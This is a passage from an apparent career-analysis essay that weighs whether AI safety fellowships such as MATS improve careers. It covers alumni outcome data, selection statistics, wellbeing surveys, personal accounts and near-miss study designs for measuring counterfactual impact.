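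Publication rates also depend heavily on how long people have had to publish. Only 14 percent of the ninth MATS cohort had published anything, but they had had about six months to do so, compared with roughly two years for the sixth. Within the sixth cohort, 94 percent of those who stayed for the extension had published, against 62 percent of those who did not. MATS selects the people who stay, and they get more time to finish a paper, so the gap is not a reliable measure of the effect of staying.

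### Nine fellowships

MATS might be an exception, since it is large and hard to get into. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at 647 profiles of former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, ERA and the one run by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. Of these, 21.5 percent had done at least one other fellowship. 12.4 percent had done one before the fellowship being studied and 11.1 percent had done one after it, including 13 people who had done both. At ERA, 20.2 percent went on to another fellowship, compared with 6.9 percent at MATS.

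Clay thought this looked inefficient, because he had chosen programmes that ought to lead straight to a job. Readers replied that students often do several internships before they graduate, and that some people need six months of funding and mentoring instead of three. Both views could be right, since a second fellowship would give Alice a few more months of pay and training but also leave her without a permanent job for that time. The 11.1 percent is probably too low, because some people in the dataset were still in their fellowships, and people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

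Clay also estimated that about 80 percent of alumni were working in AI safety. He made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, with no formal definition of safety work. He could find only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he guessed that these were a third to a half of the total. If he saw half of all alumni, the true share could be from 40 to 90 percent, and if he saw a third, from 27 to 93 percent.

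The people he missed may well differ from those he found. He found 218 profiles of MATS fellows, but the programme had reported 446. One reader suspected that many of the others had left AI safety and removed the fellowship from their profiles because new employers would not recognise it. The reader added that senior people in the field might also remove it, to avoid messages from strangers. Missing the first group would make the 80 percent figure too high, and missing the second would make it too low.

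When another reader asked how many alumni worked at the companies building the most advanced AI, and in what roles, Clay roughly estimated that 4.5 percent, around 30 people, worked there outside the safety teams. Whether that is a bad result depends on one's theory of change. Some of them may make their company more careful, and others may speed up the technology they were worried about. On Clay's figures, about 18 people did safety work for each person in this group. If everyone in safety work did the same amount of good, each person in the smaller group would have to do 18 times that amount of harm to cancel it out. That sounds unlikely, but the comparison only holds if the safety work helps.

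### Does holding the approved view predict success?

Alice has worked hard on her theory of change and might hope that a good one would at least help her get in. MATS has related data. It asked applicants for summer 2026 to rank AI risks, then scored from 0 to 100 how closely each ranking matched a reference ordering. MATS calls this a theory-of-change score, though it covers only the start of a theory like Alice's. Two people could agree about which risks matter most and have quite different ideas about how to reduce them.

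MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with mentors' decisions at the last stage, when they reviewed the remaining applicants and ranked the ones they wanted. Mentors can rank more people than there are places, so MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* warns that being ranked is not the same as getting an offer.

| Applicants, by score | Average score | Share ranked by at least one mentor's team |
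|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants in the highest fifth were about four times as likely to make a mentor's list as those in the lowest. Even so, nearly 85 percent of the highest fifth did not make one.

MATS measures the relationship by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.646. If someone picks one applicant at random from those the mentors ranked and another from those they did not, the ranked applicant will have the higher score 64.6 percent of the time, counting a tie as half. A useless score would give 50 percent and a perfect one 100. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.607 to 0.688, so chance is a poor explanation, but the score still puts many pairs in the wrong order.

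Counting the kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in gave an AUC of only 0.525, barely better than chance. A combined rating of research, technical and soft skills reached 0.82 among applicants for empirical research, but that figure is inflated because MATS used the rating to decide who reached the last stage. Among those who reached it, the skills rating had an AUC of 0.68 and the risk score 0.612. Skill seems to have mattered somewhat more than agreement at that point, although the confidence intervals overlap.

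The link between agreement and selection has several possible explanations. Applicants who have thought hard about AI risk may do better research. But applicants who have spent a lot of time around the field will also know which ranking people expect, and probably how to write a good application. Mentors may also prefer people who share their priorities. The score measures agreement with the reference ordering, which could be wrong, and if it is, MATS is slightly more likely to select people who share the mistake.

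### Whether the score predicts good work

Selection is only a prediction that someone will do well, and the obvious test is whether high scorers later impressed their mentors. MATS could not run this test on the summer fellows in its May 2026 analysis because they had no evaluations yet, and its studies of earlier cohorts use other measures.

The nearest evidence is in MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* Reviewers had scored earlier applicants on AI safety motivation, research independence, publication record and technical execution. Together the four scores explained 16 percent of the variation in mentors' evaluations among 86 fellows from the eighth cohort, and 18 percent among 59 from the ninth. Motivation alone cannot have explained more than that in those samples, and may have explained much less. Being motivated to work on AI safety is also different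 from agreeing with a list of risks.

In three cohorts, applicants who did well on a coding test were clearly more likely to be admitted (AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78). But among those admitted, test scores had almost no relationship with how mentors judged their work.

Coding ability may still be useful despite this. Applicants who did badly on the test but still won a place probably had other strengths that made up for it, which would hide the value of coding among the fellows. For the same reason, a careful grasp of the risks might help people do good work even if the theory-of-change score turns out to have no relationship with the summer cohort's evaluations.

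References follow a milder version of this pattern. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that fellows in the ninth cohort with a referee at an AI safety organisation got an average evaluation of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. Once MATS took the reviewers' own scores into account, having such a referee did not help predict a fellow's evaluation. Alice may need such a reference to get hired, but lacking one would be weak evidence about how well she would do the job.

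Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. A mentor who admires a fellow's experiments will also tend to rate the fellow highly on mission alignment. So even a strong link between the theory-of-change score and the mission rating would be hard to interpret.

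Fellows also write a research plan, which is closer to a theory of change than a ranking of risks is. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that reviewers' scores for these plans had a correlation of 0.23 with mentors' evaluations in the seventh cohort, 0.11 in the eighth and 0.06 in the ninth. The scores' correlation with whether the fellow later published was close to zero in all three. MATS suggests that the newest scoring system may measure something mentors don't consider, such as whether the work would reduce AI risk. Alternatively, the scores may be mostly noise.

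### What the proxies leave out

A count of people working in AI safety doesn't distinguish useful jobs from useless ones, and it leaves out anyone who went back to a software company and donates half their salary. It also goes out of date. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 former fellows at organisations ERA considers impactful. One of them is listed at GovAI, but a profile on the same page places them at Microsoft. ERA has had more than 200 fellows, so the list could be consistent with almost any success rate.

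Publication counts leave out people whose work rarely leads to papers, such as those who advise officials, manage research teams or secure a company's computers. Alice's test reports might stay confidential, and then her most useful writing would not be counted. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* calls publication a narrow outcome for a similar reason.

New organisations are harder to assess. About 10 percent of MATS alumni have co-founded one. One example is Apollo Research, whose chief executive says it almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. Data on the typical fellow's job and publications would not reflect such a rare success, but a list of founders doesn't show which organisations reduce existential risk.

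All these outcomes were also measured early. Most of the fellows finished less than five years ago. Clay says his dataset does not yet show what share are still in the field after one, two and three years. People who burn out in their fourth year would still count as successes in most of these figures.

In September 2026 MATS advertised for an analyst to help it measure its impact better. The advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), says that MATS's understanding of its own impact is more qualitative than it should be. The analyst is to collect fellows' outcomes on a regular schedule, have informed evaluators review samples of them, and estimate the value of one more fellow or mentor. That estimate requires some idea of what the fellows would have done without a place, which the alumni figures can't provide because they have no comparison group.

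## Satisfaction, health and relationships

The fellowship records show roughly how many people found work in AI safety, but not whether they like the work, sleep well or still see their old friends. Someone thinking of leaving a tolerable job would want to know these things. The evidence on them comes mostly from small surveys and people's accounts of their own careers.

In *Thank You For Your Time*, a survey of people looking for work in effective altruism, 89 percent of respondents reported negative feelings about the search, such as stress, frustration and hopelessness. Most respondents were recent graduates or had less than ten years' experience. Looking for a job is unpleasant in most fields, so the figure doesn't show that it is worse in effective altruism.

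### What people in the work report

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg's website Clearer Thinking invited users of the Effective Altruism Forum to take an anonymous survey about the psychological challenges of working on high-impact problems such as existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare and global health. People who had left such work could also take part. Greenberg gave the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They were mostly aged 25 to 45 and had typically worked in their field for less than ten years.

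| Challenge | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a fear of not being good enough for one's job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Difficulties with other people | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent chose six challenges from the list. Fifty-two percent thought the challenges hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

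These figures are rough. With about 80 answers, the true share who had considered cutting back or leaving could be anywhere from 35 to 56 percent from sampling error alone. "Burnout" covered everything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. The invitation named the survey's subject, so people with these problems had more reason to respond. If people with a given problem were twice as likely to answer as people without it, the true shares would be 52 percent for difficulty switching off, 42 percent for burnout and 29 percent for thoughts of cutting back or leaving. On the other hand, the survey may have missed people who left in a bad state and no longer read the forum. Greenberg did not give separate figures for AI safety, so Alice can't tell whether people who work on it do better or worse than people who campaign against factory farming.

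The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, had also spoken to therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They described a low-grade state of emergency, in which people check the news compulsively and feel unable to stop working. Some then alternate between bursts of intense work and exhaustion. Therapists only see people who seek help, but the pattern fits the survey's most common complaint.

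### Is this work unusually hard on people?

One forum user doubted that the danger of human extinction explains these results, and compared them with figures, found with the help of an AI model, for early-career academics.

| Clearer Thinking's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|
| 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
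| 60% reported imposter syndrome | 42% of Australian PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

Each row compares answers to similar but different questions. A student can rank work–life balance among five concerns without having much trouble switching off. Ticking "hopelessness or depression" on a list is a much lower bar than reaching a clinical threshold on a symptom questionnaire. In the last row, the academic question is stricter because it leaves out people who only thought about reducing their hours. The samples also differ. The academic figures come from several groups, including 6,320 PhD students in one survey and 7,600 postdocs in another, while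 Greenberg's respondents were fewer, often older and worked on many causes.

The forum user suspected that long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain much of the distress in the field, and that people blame the importance of their work because they find that flattering. Someone replied that academia is notorious for bad pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If AI safety workers are equally strained without those problems, the subject itself must be adding to the strain.

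That conclusion assumes that AI safety jobs are secure, and many are not. One estimate for 2025 put the staff of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. People who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many of them lasting only a few months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one person can leave a fellowship place and another can fill it in the same year. Even so, a newcomer seems likely to spend some time on short contracts, applying for the next one. Insecure work could therefore explain much of the strain in both fields.

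If short contracts are the main problem, Alice should wait for a permanent post. But a permanent post would not help much if the problem is the subject matter, and she should then find out how she reacts to thinking about catastrophe all day. A survey could distinguish these two causes by asking people in AI safety and people in ordinary software research the same questions, then comparing those with similar contracts and hours.

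### Whether the community helps or hurts

Larger surveys have found more positive results, although they cover effective altruism as a whole. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss) found that 36.8 percent of respondents thought their involvement had improved their mental health, 36.0 percent thought it had made no difference, and 16.4 percent thought it had made their mental health worse, including 2.8 percent who said much worse. The results for 2024 were similar, with 36.9 percent reporting an improvement and 14.3 percent a decline.

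Alice would probably become one of the more involved members, whose answers were more divided. In 2024, 39.9 percent of highly engaged respondents reported better mental health, compared with 32.9 percent of the less engaged. Highly engaged respondents were also about twice as likely to report worse mental health, at 18.3 percent compared with 8.9 percent.

People who left effective altruism because they were miserable rarely fill in the community's survey. If, for every four people who answered in 2024, one other had left with worse mental health, about 31 percent of the combined group would have been harmed and about 30 percent helped. Nobody knows how many people left this way, so the surveys can't show that involvement does more good than harm on average. *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, by members of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, acknowledges this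 bias but still presents the evidence as leaning slightly towards effective altruism being good or neutral for most people who engage with it. The team knows of no comparison between effective altruists and similar people outside the movement.

Satisfaction with the community has stayed steady, averaging 7.26 out of 10 in 2020, 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024. It fell to 6.95 among people who answered the 2022 survey after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. In the 2022 and 2024 surveys, people who gave more priority to AI risk tended to be more satisfied, so worrying about AI doesn't seem to make everyone unhappy. None of these questions covered jobs, though, and someone who likes the community may still dislike their job.

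Average life satisfaction was 6.6 out of 10 in a 2023 survey about mental health, compared with 7.3 in the European Union in 2018. The survey attracted unusually engaged members and probably people interested in mental health, so the average may not represent other members. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs group therapy courses for effective altruists, launched another survey in February 2026 and promised to publish the results, but none seem to be public yet.

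### After the career change

Surveys of this kind show little about how people live. A university organiser who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a workspace in the San Francisco Bay Area shared by many AI safety organisations, described life there in an essay that August. People there can work, live and spend their weekends with others in AI safety. The organiser enjoyed much of this because it made an unusual career less lonely, but it also left few places where nobody was talking about work.

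One resident arrived with good connections and a firm plan to move into the field, but burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional career. The organiser didn't think long hours alone caused the burnout, since the resident already had trouble separating work from the rest of life. A senior programme manager suggested that people in AI safety can burn out without working the longest hours, because the stakes make it hard to justify stopping.

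Some residents had more ordinary complaints about senior colleagues, such as unclear expectations and forgotten tasks. The organiser noticed that some people were excellent in an emergency but unreliable the rest of the time, and wondered whether a field where people see emergencies everywhere rewards this. Alice has worked for competent managers and would notice the difference. She could check before joining a team by asking its junior staff how often they know what their manager wants.

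Moving is another hardship, and it often affects partners too. In a survey, 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to rated the lack of well-paid local jobs as the biggest barrier, though only a moderate one on average. Somebody who moves to Berkeley for such a job leaves friends and family behind and may ask a partner to do the same.

The organiser planned to interview people in AI safety that autumn about their families, partners, old friends and former colleagues, and to interview some of those relatives, friends and colleagues too. A mother might believe that AI is dangerous and still think her son was crazy to drop out of university. An old friend might respect the work but find the person harder to talk to. Family and friends knew the person before they entered the field, so they may notice changes that new colleagues can't. About twenty interviews would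 not show how common such strains are, and the organiser was prepared to find that most relationships were fine. The organiser does not seem to have published anything from the study yet.

### Four careers

Some people have written at length about their careers, including what went wrong. One, a former economics student writing under a pseudonym, had planned to go into investment banking and donate the money. Advisers pointed out that officials who run government research programmes control far bigger budgets than a banker could give away. The student switched to computer science to qualify for such a post, despite finding programming and advanced mathematics painful.

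The student knew the standard warnings about personal fit, how well a person is likely to do in a role given their abilities and motivation. But the student had coped with military service and with living on very little, and had a grandfather who became an engineer under a communist government because the only alternative was the army. The student reasoned that most people in history had managed without choosing work they liked. The student did well for about three quarters of a programming course, then could no longer concentrate. In graduate school the student stopped attending classes and opening emails, dropped out, and spent several years unemployed in a parent's house. The student began to recover after getting a new phone and deciding to walk around town handing out CVs, which led to a job within two weeks.

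The student had a reasonable theory of change and had tested it with courses and a research assistantship, which seemed hard but survivable. These tests were too short to reveal the problem. Alice's three months at a fellowship could mislead her in the same way, so she should notice whether the work is getting easier by the end.

In the second case, the difficulty was getting a job, not the work itself. A mathematics graduate had spent years volunteering for effective altruism and expected a job at one of its organisations. In 2018 she applied for about seven, reached the final stage four times and got none of them. One organisation offered her a trial but could not provide a visa. She was unemployed or underemployed for more than two years and cried every week. In January 2020 she became a data analyst in the British civil service, and her misery ended almost immediately. She was promoted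 later that year.

She blames herself for relying on the community's judgement and applying for so few jobs. She also says she left herself no line of retreat, so failure was too horrible to think about. Her unhappiness led to worse decisions, which prolonged it. In a comparison of job titles, she would count as someone who failed to enter the field, even though she got well by giving up the search.

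A third account is by an urban planning consultant who began looking for work on existential risk at 57, after conversations with his son. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, applications and roughly 140 one-to-one meetings. He received about 50 rejections before becoming MATS's operations director in June 2025. He thought his core skills had barely changed during the search, but he had learned how the field worked and met people who could vouch for him. A reader told him he would do more good by keeping his old job and donating. He agreed this might be true, but he was somewhat burnt out on that job and wanted to take part himself.

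He could be patient because he was close to retirement, worked part-time during the search and had his family's support, whereas Alice has six months' savings. He wrote about his success shortly after starting the job, so his account doesn't show whether he still likes it.

Michelle Hutchinson has described how, in 2012, when she was considering a job at an effective altruist organisation, she and some friends wrote emails imagining why they might one day leave the movement. Her reasons were letting down her family, wanting more money, missing philosophy and not wanting to return to work after having children. She thought she would quite likely be gone in ten years. Twelve years later she was working at 80,000 Hours, and nearly all of the ten or so people on the thread were still devoting their time to helping others.

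She credits supportive colleagues, a husband who agreed with her choice, and salaries that rose well above her first offer of £15,000. She still finds it hard to decide how much to work. She also admits she was lucky. After three months of maternity leave she found that full-time motherhood did not suit her, but she can imagine having loved it.

The email thread is slightly better evidence than the other stories, because it names a group before anyone knew how things would turn out. But its members were founders and close friends of founders, with unusual influence over where they worked. Alice cannot learn from the four accounts how often careers like these go well or badly, and people are more likely to publish a story that has a lesson. The accounts can show that something is possible, which is enough to refute a claim such as "anyone tough enough for the army can get through a degree".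 They can also suggest questions she would not have thought to ask each engineer she interviews, such as what would have made them stop and whether they ever came close.

### How much the personal costs should count

The Centre for Effective Altruism's team holds that the wellbeing of people who do good matters for its own sake, because they are sentient beings too. Someone who wants to reduce existential risk because people's lives matter has the same reason to care about her own life. If her career made her suffer, she would know it, but she could only guess at her effect on the risk. Organisations that encourage people to leave their careers and cities also take on some responsibility for how those people fare, regardless of what they produce.

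That is a good reason to count her unhappiness, but it doesn't tell us how much weight to give it. In her invented chain, moving to AI safety lowered existential risk by 1.8 in ten million. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the move would save 1,440 lives in expectation. Someone who values every life equally could hardly refuse to be unhappy for a few years in exchange for that benefit.

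A commenter on LessWrong made a selfish version of this argument for accepting unhappiness. The commenter supposed that one researcher has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the critical contribution to AI safety, and that success might let that researcher live for a million years. The expected gain is then at most 100 years, so decades of unhappiness could be worth it. With Alice's chance of 1.8 in ten million, the same calculation gives her about 66 days. The altruistic version still holds at her smaller chance, but it is just as sensitive to guesses. If her work is only 51 percent likely to help and 49 percent likely to do equal harm, the expected number of lives saved falls from 1,440 to 29.

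Even someone who accepts the larger figure should only accept suffering that achieves something, and much of what the survey respondents described doesn't seem to. Greenberg guesses that at least 97 percent of the time, a frightening article reminds readers of a danger they already knew about. Feeling guilty on a day off doesn't get any work done either. So people who would sacrifice their happiness for the work and people who value happiness for its own sake can agree that most ordinary distress isn't worth accepting.

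The third view is that wellbeing is necessary for doing good work over a long period. In Rodriguez's summary, Greenberg argues that fear prepares people for short bursts of urgent action, not for years of effective work. Greenberg compares it to training for the Olympics, where even an athlete who cares only about winning takes days off. There is also some evidence for this view. In a 2019 survey, 303 effective altruists reported losing a total of 1,758 hours to mental illness over two weeks, an average of almost six hours each. 80,000 Hours' *My experience with imposter syndrome* describes a new researcher who worked long hours for fear of seeming incompetent, came close to burnout and developed a strain injury that still flared up four years later. Hutchinson found that she could work significantly longer hours in roles she enjoyed.

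The strength of this argument depends on how much time is left. Suppose Alice could work 60 hours a week for two years and then quit, or 40 hours a week for eight years. At 50 weeks a year, the first option gives 6,000 hours and the second 16,000. But if only the next two years matter, as someone persuaded by 80,000 Hours' appeal about 2027 might think, the second option gives only 4,000 useful hours, and the first is better unless tiredness makes each hour at least a third less useful. If that deadline turns out to be wrong, Alice will have burned out early without good reason, and 80,000 Hours has already moved its expected date for AGI back once.

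Distress and motivation may also have a common cause. One forum user pointed out that people both work hard on AI safety and worry about it because they believe the stakes are enormous. Greenberg concedes that harsh self-criticism often gets results, but says it does psychological harm and suggests trying other motives on small tasks first. For Alice, that seems wiser than waiting to start until she feels calm, or assuming that she must be miserable to be serious.

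These views conflict when the most useful job available to Alice would make her unhappy and nobody else could do it nearly as well. She may decide to accept that for herself. If she has a partner or children, they would be worse off too, and expecting to save many lives does not mean she has their consent. Hutchinson's husband agreed with her choice, and she gives this as one of the reasons she stayed.

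## Whether the path caused the outcome

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78 percent of respondents were working on alignment. Before Alice treats that as a reason to apply, she needs to know how many of them would have been working on it anyway. No one can observe the same person both with and without the fellowship, so she has to compare fellows with other people, and the answer depends heavily on whom she chooses.

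### How a useless programme can look successful

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship. Two hundred of them are strong applicants, and each has a 60 percent chance of finding work in AI safety within two years. The other 800 have a 10 percent chance each. The fellowship takes 100 people and chooses fairly well, so 80 of its fellows are strong. It doesn't change anyone's chances of finding work.

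| Group | People | Found work in AI safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Rejected applicants | 900 | 150 | 17% |
| Fellows who answered the alumni survey | 60 | 40 | 67% |

The fellows find work three times as often as the rejected applicants, but only because they were stronger when they applied. If Alice is a strong applicant, her chance of finding work is 60 percent whether she gets in or not. The last row assumes that 80 percent of the fellows who found work answer the survey, compared with 40 percent of those who didn't. The programme could also improve its figures by being more selective. If all 100 fellows were strong, 60 percent would find work, even though the fellowship still wouldn't improve their chances.

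People who leave can distort reports of satisfaction in a similar way. Suppose 100 engineers start testing AI models. Half would rate the job 8 out of 10, and the other half would rate it 4. Two years later the unhappy half have left. A survey of the teams would then give an average of 8, although the average for people starting the job was 6 and nobody had come to like it more. Alice would be starting the job, so the 6 is the better guide for her.

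Programmes sometimes try to get around these problems by asking alumni what would have happened otherwise. In one MATS survey, 78 percent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" could mean anything from a slight chance to a substantial one. In its analysis of a later survey, MATS warns that the credit alumni give it is subjective, not a controlled estimate. Levitt's volunteers often misjudged what they would do within two months, and it is harder for alumni to judge what they would have done without the programme.

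Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* shows how much such answers depend on who replies. AI Safety Camp is one of the oldest training programmes in the field. Four of the 24 alumni who answered (16.7 percent) believed the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it made no such difference to anyone who didn't answer, the figure falls to four out of 249, or 1.6 percent. Arb Research considered 7.9 percent its most reasonable estimate. With only 24 respondents, the true share even among people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 37 percent.

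The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors had attended the camp. Holton and Yagudin disclose both facts. They also say that Holton investigated independently but that the directors and organisers could comment before publication.

### Who would have had the job otherwise

A fellowship might get Alice a job and still add little to AI safety, because somebody else might have done the job nearly as well. Probably Good's *Counterfactual impact* (2023) calls this replaceability, and Henderson's role in the smallpox programme was an example. If Alice would do work worth 100 units a year on the testing team and the next-best applicant would do 90, the team gains 10 units a year by hiring her. What the other applicant does instead also matters, and MacKinlay's essay discusses displaced applicants.

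A placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the post. Surveys of alumni address only the first condition, and checking the second requires asking employers. 80,000 Hours has come close to doing this, noting 15 headhunting placements in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

People disagree about how often an equally good applicant is available. One review of hiring in AI safety concluded that the field mainly lacks senior mentors, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people who build new programmes. That would make junior researchers relatively easy to replace. Someone who works on talent programmes reports that important institutions compete ruthlessly for a small pool of qualified people. Both could be true, since a thousand applicants may include very few whom an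 employer would trust with the work. Researchers could investigate how replaceable applicants are by measuring how long vacancies stay open and how often employers advertise them again. They could also ask each hiring manager who else reached the final round and what would have happened if the successful applicant had not applied.

### What 17 programmes have published

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety looked at how 17 talent programmes measure their own impact. The programmes included MATS, BlueDot Impact, ERA, AI Safety Camp and an Anthropic fellowship. The reviewer used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the programme's website.

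| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome, including overheads | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

The reviewer counted at least $70 million in funding for such programmes. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, advertises that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but does not define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs, a research programme, reports that 90 percent of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. Talos, a fellowship, gives its figure of 70 percent (58 of 83) in an appeal for donations.

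The reviewer thought that the organisations with the most money tended to share the fewest details. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that AI Safety Camp had probably commissioned an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had less need to. He added that MATS has the most money of all and tries to publish a lot, and that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results. The review therefore covers what outsiders can check. Some programmes or their funders may know more, but that doesn't help Alice, who is an outsider.

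### Comparing the last ones in with the first ones out

Every programme in the review scores its applicants, rejects most of them, and keeps their contact details. The reviewer proposed using these records for a near-miss comparison, which compares people just above a programme's admission cutoff with people just below it. Fellows are stronger on average than rejected applicants, but the last person admitted is probably much like the first person rejected. If the imaginary fellowship ran this comparison, it would find that people on both sides of the cutoff got jobs at about the same rate, and the fellowship would no longer appear successful.

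A study of this kind would go roughly as follows.

1. The researchers decide what counts as success. The reviewer suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
2. They post these definitions and their planned analysis publicly, with a date, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they could try several definitions and keep the most flattering one.
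3. They take the old application scores and pick out the people near the cutoff. They need those people's consent or another documented legal basis, because applicants supplied the information for a different purpose.
4. They look up what each person is doing now on LinkedIn and in published papers, so the result does not depend on who answers a survey.
5. Somebody who does not know who was admitted decides whether each person's current job counts as AI safety. This is called blind coding. In practice a colleague would first have to delete the fellowship from each profile.
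6. They compare the two groups.

With enough people, the researchers can use a more exact method called regression discontinuity. They plot success against application score, fit one line to the people below the cutoff and another to those above it, and measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff. Both lines may slope upwards because stronger applicants do better anyway, so only a jump at the cutoff suggests that the programme made a difference.

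The method works only if people near the cutoff are alike, and there is some evidence for this. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that the application information it analysed explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later evaluations in three cohorts. MATS concludes that fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants are "largely guesswork". Separately, a senior researcher compared first impressions of 60 junior researchers with later ones. The ratings typically shifted by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and the two who turned out strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

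Researchers have used near-miss designs to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, compared people who took public-service fellowships with finalists who did not take part. The finalists were more likely than the fellows to end up in universities, consulting, law firms or other private companies. The lab found no clear evidence that fellows were more likely to have a job at all, and concluded that fellowships can help bring early-career people into the public sector and keep them there. A comparison like this is weaker if many of the finalists turned down a place, since they may have been less keen on government to begin with.

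### Where the cutoff is, and how many people are near it

The comparison would be harder at MATS than the outline suggests, because MATS has no single final cutoff. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* explains that in summer 2026, the about 600 applicants whom an AI model had scored highest went on to the last stage. Mentors and teams then each ranked their own applicants.

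The cutoff at 600 is a clear threshold, but only about one in five people who passed it got an offer. If the fellowship raises a fellow's chance of a safety job by 15 percentage points, people who barely passed the cutoff would gain perhaps 3 points on average, which is far too little to detect among a few hundred applicants.

A better comparison might be between the last person on each mentor's list who got an offer and the first person on that mentor's waiting list. MATS put about 63 people on waiting lists that summer. The researchers should still count anyone who later got a place because somebody else dropped out with the waiting list, since moving the most sought-after people into the fellows' group would make the fellows look better.

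Sixty-three is still not many. Suppose half of the fellows near the cutoff find safety jobs, compared with 35 percent of the near-misses. With 60 people on each side, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way, so even this large effect might be due to chance. The researchers would need around 170 people on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Most programmes in the field are smaller than MATS, so the reviewer wants several to pool their data.

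Many people who narrowly miss one fellowship get into another, so even a large and careful study would compare MATS with the next-best option rather than with no fellowship. That comparison suits Alice, who wants to know whether MATS is better for her than whatever else she would do. It is less useful to a funder who wants to know whether fellowships in general are worth paying for.

The study would also count benefits to the fellow that don't benefit the field. If employers prefer applicants with MATS on their CV, fellows will get jobs that would otherwise have gone to equally good applicants who narrowly missed a place. The comparison would show a large effect even if the number of people working on AI safety stayed the same. Employers might save some time choosing between applicants, as one reader of the review pointed out, and that has some value.

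### Would measuring it be worth the trouble?

Kidd objected that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and doesn't need to be the only reason they get hired. He added that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants, who would presumably go somewhere better if they could. In an earlier MATS report, 10 percent of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

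Entering the field sooner is a real benefit, and its value depends on how much time is left to work. If a fellowship gets Alice into the field six months earlier, she gains a quarter of the useful time if only the next two years matter, but 2.5 percent if the next twenty do. Kidd expects AGI within a few years, so he can consistently care a lot about those six months. But a claim that a fellowship speeds up entry also needs a comparison. The reviewer answered that researchers can see how long each person took to find a first job in the field and compare fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected.

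Most of Kidd's other objections were to a bolder proposal from a commenter with a background in global health, who suggested that MATS choose fellows at random from its best applicants for one round, then follow both those chosen and those not chosen for several years. Kidd replied that mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose the fellows, and that the best mentors won't work with people they did not choose. He said strong mentors are also scarcer than strong fellows, and that with so little time left he did not want to lower the quality of any cohort. He added that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear.

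These are serious objections to a lottery, although some people thought a limited one would be fair if the ranking of the top applicants is mostly noise. One suggested giving the losers a certificate saying they had made the final group. But the reviewer had proposed a study of past applicants, which would not change who gets in, force a fellow on any mentor or make any cohort worse. It also would not require an 18-month wait, because by May 2026 people in the sixth MATS cohort had already had about two years to find work. The older cohorts are difficult to study because each team judged its own applicants, so there was no common score.

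Kidd also argued that near-term proxies can be very misleading, because most of the value of AI safety work lies in reducing a risk that nobody can observe. He mentioned the dispute over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback helped or harmed safety. He therefore thought a good evaluator would need to understand AI safety strategy as well as statistics, and such people are hard to hire. He would like an independent organisation to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for charities, and would fund one himself if he had no conflict of interest.

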